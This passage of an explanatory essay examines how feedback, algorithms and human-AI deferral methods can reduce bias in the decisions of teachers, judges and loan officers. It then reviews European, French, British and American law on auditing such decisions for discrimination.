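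On a grading scale from 3 to 10, the gap between native and immigrant students was 0.35 points smaller among teachers who had the early offer. Immigrant students' grades were 0.2 points higher and native students' 0.15 points lower. Immigrant students were also about six percentage points less likely to fail.

Some teachers may have overcorrected. At the end of earlier school years, teachers had graded immigrant students about 0.1 points lower than native students with the same score on an anonymous national test. The effect of the feedback was about 0.23 points when converted to the end-of-year scale. Students don't take the national test in January, so the researchers couldn't check whether the new grades were closer to what students deserved. They also couldn't measure how long the effect lasted, because the comparison group got its own results within two weeks.

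This feedback worked even though an IAT score is very weak evidence of whether a particular person discriminates. A second experiment suggests that the score still mattered. Alesina and colleagues sent 179 other teachers a general message about bias and also told about half of them their own scores. Three weeks later, the teachers graded ten short tests that the researchers had randomly given immigrant or native names. On average, adding the personal score made no difference to the grading gap between the two groups of names. But teachers with strong stereotypes narrowed the gap only if they had learned their own score, and the effect came from those who had expected a better one.

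A good score may have made teachers less generous to immigrants. Among teachers with no measured stereotypes, those who received only the general message graded work under immigrant names an estimated 0.42 points higher than work of the same quality under native names. Those who also learned their score graded the two groups about the same. Here the reassurance removed an unjustified bonus, but it could do harm if an inaccurate test leads a biased officer to believe she has nothing to correct.

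Will Dobbie, one of the economists behind the bail studies described earlier, and his colleagues gave judges in two court systems training and accurate statistics on the racial gap in their own release rates. This ought to be better than showing them an IAT score, because the statistics describe their actual decisions. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026), a student newspaper's account of a talk Dobbie gave, most judges had been wrong about the gap. Their beliefs became more accurate, but the gap did not change.

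The feedback was probably similar to that planned in *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York* (Dobbie and Yang, 2022), a registered trial with about 180 judges. Half of the judges would privately receive personal tips, their own release rates, and the share of released defendants who came to court and weren't rearrested, with updates about every six months.

The newspaper gives no figures, so the experiment may have missed a small improvement. But there are good reasons why the judges might not have changed. A teacher who wants to be fairer can round up a 5.5, but a judge who learns that she releases 80% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants doesn't know which of the remaining 30% of Black defendants she should have released. She may also think that differences in risk justify the gap.

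The feedback judges received may also have been too private. The NBA study became national news, and Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling the referees privately would have worked. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned test of public report cards showing how many people each judge detains, the judge's average cash bail and the racial gaps in both. Publicity would give judges a stronger motive to close the gaps, but it wouldn't help them decide which defendants to release, and judges facing elections, as we saw, changed their decisions without making better ones.

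### Showing people a model of themselves

The loan officer may accept that bias exists and still not see it in her own work. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested whether an algorithm could help people recognize their own bias. Participants rated Airbnb listings or ride-hailing drivers based on relevant facts, such as star ratings, and a name or photograph that revealed race, age, sex or attractiveness. They then saw either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much the irrelevant detail had influenced the ratings they saw.

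Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants saw more bias in ratings when they believed an algorithm had made them, even when the researchers had secretly shown them their own ratings. A cash bonus for matching another participant's assessment didn't remove the difference.

In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves by their thoughts and others by their results. An officer who remembers thinking only about income concludes that she was fair. She can't remember an algorithm's reasoning, so she judges it by whom it refused. In the last experiment, participants could also correct the ratings. They made more corrections when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, and the corrected ratings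 were less biased.

The bank could train a model on each officer's past decisions and ask her to criticise the model. This is promising, but participants in the experiments corrected old ratings of imaginary rentals, and the results don't show whether they would rate the next listing more fairly. The officer might also blame the software for bias in her own decisions, which Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, compares to blaming a mirror for a bruise.

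Logg's example is an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that learned from past hiring decisions to favour CVs with words such as "executed" and "captured". Most of the applicants who used those words were men. If such words aren't useful for judging the applicant, she suggests removing them before managers read the CVs, so that managers don't have to notice or resist their own bias. This changes how people make a judgement, which *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* lists as a separate strategy from changing their ability or motivation. The judges' results are a reason to try this strategy when feedback fails.

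### Letting software choose who decides

Hybrid methods don't need to persuade the expert at all. They take some decisions away from her or send them to someone else.

Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, add a few short rules to a person's decisions. If an application meets an approval rule, the software approves it. Otherwise, if it meets a refusal rule, the software refuses it. The person's own decision stands in every other case. The method searches for rules that keep down both the number of errors and this measure of unfairness:

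unfairness = | share of qualified people approved in A − share of qualified people approved in B |

If the officer approves 80% of the group A applicants who would repay and 60% of those in group B, her unfairness is 20 percentage points. No single set of rules is best on both measures, so the software offers several and a manager has to choose one.

In one example, a simulated decision-maker predicted who earned at least $50,000. It made errors in 16% of cases, and the gap between men and women was 18 points. The added rules cut the gap to four points and raised errors only to 17%. However, one of the rules classified wives with enough education as high earners and made no such allowance for husbands. A bank using that rule would treat a married man worse than a married woman with an identical file. The bank's decisions would also be solely automated whenever a rule applied.

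The software needs *true labels*, the correct answers for at least some past cases. It starts with none and has a fixed budget to buy them, which it spends mostly on cases where its best rules give uncertain predictions. In medicine, a label might be the verdict of an expert panel. To get a label for a loan applicant whom the officer refused, the bank would have to lend €8,000 and wait to see whether the applicant repaid it.

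Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, developed a method for choosing between several people. It trains a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "deferrer", which decides how much weight to give the classifier and each expert in a particular case. Training minimises:

total loss = α₁ × classifier's loss + α₂ × loss of the combined decision

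Loss is a penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions, and the two α values set how much each part counts. Training both parts together lets the classifier adapt to the experts' strengths. If one officer is reliable on self-employed applicants and another on salaried ones, the deferrer can learn to send each file to the officer who is reliable on that type, even though it doesn't have all the information the officers have. Other versions limit how many experts the deferrer can use, add a penalty for using their time, or are designed to reduce errors in every group.

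This needs a lot of data, because the bank must have true labels for the training cases and past decisions by the officers on at least some of them. Keswani and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on posts that crowdworkers had checked for offensive language, but not with judges or loan officers. It beat the classifier alone, and the fairness versions reduced gaps between dialects.

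Routing files away from a biased officer protects applicants sooner than waiting for her to improve, but she may never learn why she stopped getting certain files. The deferrer also relies on her old decisions, so the bank should occasionally send her those files again, with a second officer checking them, to find out whether she has changed.

### How a challenge can backfire

An officer may give in to the model to protect herself from blame, as Kentucky's bail judges may have done. Counting how often she changes her mind won't reveal this, so the bank could use test files again, with 50 correct challenges and 50 deliberately wrong ones. An officer who accepts 40 of the correct challenges and 10 of the wrong ones is thinking about them. One who accepts 45 of the correct challenges and 42 of the wrong ones is mostly just agreeing with the model.

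Officers may also lose their independent judgement without noticing. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy. Yet participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking officers whether the model sways them is therefore a poor check. A better one is to leave some files unchallenged and see whether officers' judgements on them drift towards the model's.

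If the bank rewards officers for a smaller approval gap, they can close it by refusing applicants at random. If it rewards agreement with the model, an officer in a blind-first system can guess the score and enter it as her own opinion, so the record no longer shows her independent judgment. The bank should instead compare approvals at the same level of risk and check whether the loans are repaid.

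Who receives the challenges also matters. Suppose a trainee and a senior officer each wrongly refuse 20 group B applicants, but the model challenges only trainees. The trainee will have 20 disputes on her record and the senior officer none, so the bank will probably retrain only the trainee. Challenging only refusals is also a mistake, because it raises approvals whether or not the officer was too strict. The bank could avoid both problems by challenging a random sample of everyone's disputed decisions, including the managers'.

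### Who decides if they still disagree?

When an expert and a model disagree, the usual view is that the expert should decide. She may have information the model lacks, she can explain herself to the applicant, and she can take responsibility. This case is strong if she can name a fact that someone else could check, such as that the applicant's job ends next month. It is much weaker if she only repeats that a gap in employment worries her, since that is the judgement in dispute.

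The argument for following the model is that it may have the better record in these cases. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk tool did worse than the tool. But a model that does well on average can still have a faulty target or missing data, and if its answer always prevails, the officer's involvement is no longer meaningful. Where the law allows it, following the model makes most sense for frequent, low-stakes decisions whose outcomes the organisation can measure.

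A second officer can settle the dispute without judging her own work. Suppose the model is right in 60 of 100 disputed files and the first officer in the other 40. A second officer who picks the right side 75% of the time is right more often than either. If she shares her colleague's prejudice and is right only half the time, the bank would do better to follow the model. The bank also has to pay for her time, and 20 disputes at 15 minutes each would take five hours of her day.

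A hospital or court can instead agree in advance to risk the less harmful mistake when the expert and the model disagree. A hospital could test for a heart attack if either the doctor or the model rates the risk as high, and a court could release a defendant unless the judge's and the model's assessments both support detention. Nobody has to work out which is right, but the hospital will order more needless tests, and the court will release some people who don't return for their hearings.

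For the €8,000 loan, neither mistake is clearly worse, because a wrong approval can leave the applicant with a debt he can't repay. The bank should let the first officer refuse if she has found a new fact a colleague can verify, and otherwise let the second officer decide. It should also regularly check whether second officers are right more often than the model in the disputes they settle.

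## Does the law allow human decisions to be audited this way?

European and American law usually allows a bank to check its own loan officers for bias, but rarely requires it. A European bank may struggle to get lawful access to the data it needs, and its officers have rights of their own. In France, comparing named judges in this way is a crime.

### More checks on software than on people

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group:

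impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose an employer's software selects 45% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.89. Its recruiter selects 45% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The employer must publish the first ratio but doesn't have to calculate or publish the second.

The EU's AI Act has a similar imbalance. Developers of high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring models, will have to look for bias in their training data, but a bank whose officers decide without software has no such duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that amended the Act, moved the start of the developers' duty to December 2027.

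There are reasons to be stricter with software than with people. One model can decide cases for dozens of banks, and it is easier to examine than a person. But an employer can avoid a software audit by replacing a fairly good tool with a recruiter who makes worse decisions.

Some laws do cover human decisions. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, whether a person or software makes the decision. This duty doesn't specifically require a statistical audit, and it doesn't apply to judges' decisions. Its best-known use in this area also concerned software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not checking whether its facial recognition system was biased by race or sex.

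The EU's 2023 pay transparency directive goes further, though only for pay. Larger employers must report the gap between men's and women's pay. If the gap in any category of workers is 5% or more, and the employer can neither justify it nor fix it within six months, the employer must review its pay with workers' representatives.

The United States is giving up one of its oldest checks of this kind. Large employers had to report their employees' race and sex to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The EEOC voted in July 2026 to scrap the reports, according to Morrissette's appeal to save them, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (2026). The agency confirmed the decision on 8 December, ending a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops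 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The reports counted employees, not rejected applicants, so they could suggest where to look for discrimination but couldn't show that a recruiter had discriminated.

### The data an audit needs

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm needs to know the students' race to discover that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and so does anyone auditing the teachers.

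The GDPR forbids organisations from using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, unless an exception applies. Sex and age don't count as sensitive, so our bank could compare its approvals of men and women fairly easily. If groups A and B are ethnic groups, it needs the applicants' explicit consent or a law that permits the audit. Applicants who suspect discrimination may be the least willing to tell a bank their ethnicity, so those who consent may not be typical of all applicants.

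Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 permits such audits. It lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups, but not to make decisions about particular people.

The bank could instead guess ethnicity from names and addresses. The guesses may themselves count as sensitive data, and they make gaps look smaller. Suppose the groups are equally large, the bank approves 70% of group A and 55% of group B, and it puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. It would then measure:

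- Group A: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67%
- Group B: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 70 = 58%

The real gap of 15 points would look like nine.

### What the amended AI Act permits

Until July 2026, the AI Act let only developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added, extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. The organisation must show that:

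- using the data is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work
- it protects the data and limits who can see them
- no other party receives or has access to them
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends

The Commission proposed a looser standard of necessity, but Parliament and the Council raised it to "strict necessity", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities also wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. Article 4a does not require organisations that use AI to look for bias.

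Lawmakers wrote the article with biased AI in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers biased people. The most plausible reading depends on how the bank makes and checks its decisions.

| What the bank wants to check | Does Article 4a permit it to use ethnicity data? |
|---|---|
| Software that refuses applicants | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Officers' overrides of a model | Probably |
| Officers who decide without AI, using a machine-learning model as the benchmark | Doubtful |
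| Officers who decide without AI, by counting approvals | No |

The case for including overrides is that the regulation's preamble mentions biases that result from the actions of organisations using high-risk AI. Such a bias seems to arise when an officer overrides the model for group A but not for group B.

The benchmark model is harder to classify. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's broad definition of an AI system, which a model that predicts defaults would normally meet. The bank could argue that it uses AI and is looking for bias, which is all that the wording requires. But the preamble is about bias in AI systems or in how organisations use them, and a court may not accept that buying software entitles a bank to use its applicants' ethnicity data. If the argument succeeded, the bank could use those data for a complicated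 audit that uses the model but not for a simple count of approvals, which makes little sense.

The conditions also suit a developer better than an auditor. If no other party may access the data, the bank may be unable to share them with an independent researcher. If it has to delete them after correcting the bias, it can't use them to check a year later whether the bias has returned. University researchers can't rely on Article 4a for a model they build purely for science, because the Act doesn't apply to such models. They need a basis in the GDPR and national law instead.

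### France's ban on profiling judges

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a French tax lawyer who wrote machine-learning tools in his spare time, analysed court decisions about asylum and orders to leave the country. Some judges rejected nearly every case and others very few, according to the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen in *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019). Langford and Madsen found the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and the courts assigned cases at random. Benesty and a friend put the results online with the judges' names. In *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*, Benesty recalls that he sent his slides to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, before publication, and later learned that nobody had replied because the court's browser couldn't open the link.

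Since March 2019, French law has prohibited anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018), the proposal that became the ban, was meant to prevent people from showing, for example, that a judge is harsher than a colleague or rules for women more often than for men. A bias audit might look for the second pattern.

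The main argument for the ban is judicial independence. French judges said that statistics that named them would push them towards the average outcome. A judge who grants asylum because her rate looks low is not deciding the case on its merits. A 2017 official inquiry also raised concerns about litigants choosing their court and about campaigns against individual judges, according to *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, another of Benesty's articles. France's constitutional court accepted the concern about litigants choosing courts when it upheld the ban.

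The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, adds a statistical objection. French judges often decide in panels whose members change at almost every hearing, so a table of results by presiding judge may attribute her colleagues' votes to her. This is a good reason to distrust such a table, but it doesn't apply to judges who sit alone.

Langford and Madsen accept that judges need protection from harassment, but argue that the ban violates freedom of expression. The ban covers academic research as well as commercial rankings, and might even cover a traditional legal article about one judge's reasoning. They also think that hiding variation between judges weakens the courts' authority in the long run.

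Researchers can still study whole courts instead of individual judges, as one French analytics company expected to do, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. But a court's average can hide differences between its judges. Suppose one judge rules for 80% of men and 40% of women, and a colleague with the same caseload does the reverse. The court's figure is 60% for both men and women, and the ban prevents anyone from finding out why. The best American bail studies compare lenient and strict judges, which also requires knowing which judge decided each case.

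The dispute has since moved to whether published rulings should name judges. In *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a working group chaired by Daniel Ludet, a retired judge, almost unanimously recommended removing the names, after threats against judges on social media. The group proposed letting researchers and companies apply for licences to use fuller versions of the rulings, but its draft law kept the ban on profiling.

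A 2026 criminal justice bill included a similar rule. One argument for it in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, was that generative AI could be used to profile court staff. Opponents replied that judges deliver justice in the name of the people and should not do so anonymously. In June the house voted to delete the rule, adopting amendments including Houlié (2026), *Amendement n° 6*. The vote did not affect the 2019 ban.

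The worry about pressure on judges is reasonable, but it mostly concerns publishing their names. A narrower law could let approved researchers compare judges by code number and publish the results without identifying anyone. This would protect judges almost as well and still let researchers find out whether getting asylum depends on who hears the case.

### The rights of the person under audit

A loan officer has less independence than a judge, and her employer can normally review her work. But her decisions are also her personal data, so under the GDPR the bank needs a lawful basis for the audit and has to tell her how it is using the data. In Germany, the bank also needs the works council's agreement before using software to monitor her performance.

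The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers. A model that scores loan officers for bias could therefore be high-risk, and the bank would need a human to oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply. If the bank's software automatically dismissed an officer because of her score, she would have much the same claim to a human decision as a loan applicant does.

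These protections matter because an audit can be wrong. If a bank tests 100 impartial officers with a method that wrongly flags 5% of them, it will probably accuse about five. The bank could identify officers by code number during the analysis and look up a name only when a second test, on new files, confirms the result.

### Statistics in court: *McCleskey v. Kemp*

Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus and colleagues of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. Courts had imposed death sentences in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

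In 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected McCleskey's claim by five to four. The majority assumed that the study was valid but held that he had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. It reasoned that each jury is different and weighs countless facts, and that the state couldn't practically call jurors to explain themselves years later. It also feared that accepting the argument would open every criminal sentence to similar challenges.

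Justice Brennan's dissent cited figures for cases about as serious as McCleskey's, in which 34% of defendants were sentenced to death if the victim was white and 14% if the victim was Black. At those rates, 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person, or 59%, would have been spared if the victim had been Black. This made it more likely than not that race had decided the sentence, though nobody could identify which 20 defendants it had affected.

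The majority's objection that the disparity could not be attributed to any one decision-maker had some force, because the study combined the decisions of many prosecutors and juries. The objection is much weaker against an audit of one loan officer who has decided thousands of applications herself and can explain her decisions. The Court accepted that statistics can carry more weight in employment cases, where fewer factors matter and the employer can respond.

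### When the bank has to explain itself

EU equality law makes statistics more useful to the person who complains. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services such as loans, an applicant has to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The bank must then prove that it didn't discriminate.

In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, men at a Danish company earned on average 6.85% more than women, and nobody outside management could tell how it set individual pay. The EU's Court of Justice held that in such a system, a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees was enough to require the employer to justify its pay practices. In *Enderby* (1993), the Court told national judges to check that the figures cover enough people and don't reflect chance or a short-term effect.

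If an applicant from group B shows that a bank officer approves 20% of group A applicants but only 5% of group B applicants with the same risk score, a court could presume discrimination. The bank would then have to show that it refused her for another reason. The applicant wouldn't have to prove that the officer discriminated intentionally or knowingly, so the law can apply to implicit bias without anyone having to measure it.

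This might not have helped a defendant like McCleskey in Europe, because the directive's rule on proof doesn't apply to criminal procedures. The applicant also has to obtain the figures. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, though a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information.

A bank that audits its officers may therefore produce evidence against itself. American credit law partly addresses this by keeping some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending in matched testers, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files.

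### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports. Disparate-impact liability can make a neutral rule unlawful because of its effects, as in *Griggs*. That September the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to Dorsey (2025).

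The Justice Department then removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs already couldn't bring disparate impact claims under those rules, National Law Review notes, so nobody can now use the rules to challenge disparate impact. The Transportation and Labor departments followed in June and July 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026). The Education Department followed later in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

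On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department also declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines on hiring unconstitutional. It argued that they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer may use an aptitude test with unequal results if the test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the test caused the gap and suggest an equally effective alternative.

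This is the government's position, not a court ruling. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute, still allows disparate-impact claims. HR Law Watch points out that workers can bring these claims privately, and that state and local laws may allow them too.

The Justice Department's rule still explicitly allows statistics as evidence of intent, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department erases disparate impact liability*. An audit showing that an officer holds group B to a stricter standard could therefore still support a claim of deliberate discrimination. Audits are now much less useful under federal law for challenging a neutral rule, such as one about time at an address, that excludes group B for no good reason.

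In July 2026 a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, narrowed the law on lending further by removing disparate impact from the regulations on equal access to credit. Lenders will face claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails and other documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. Such evidence is unlikely to exist when an officer doesn't know that she treats group B more strictly.
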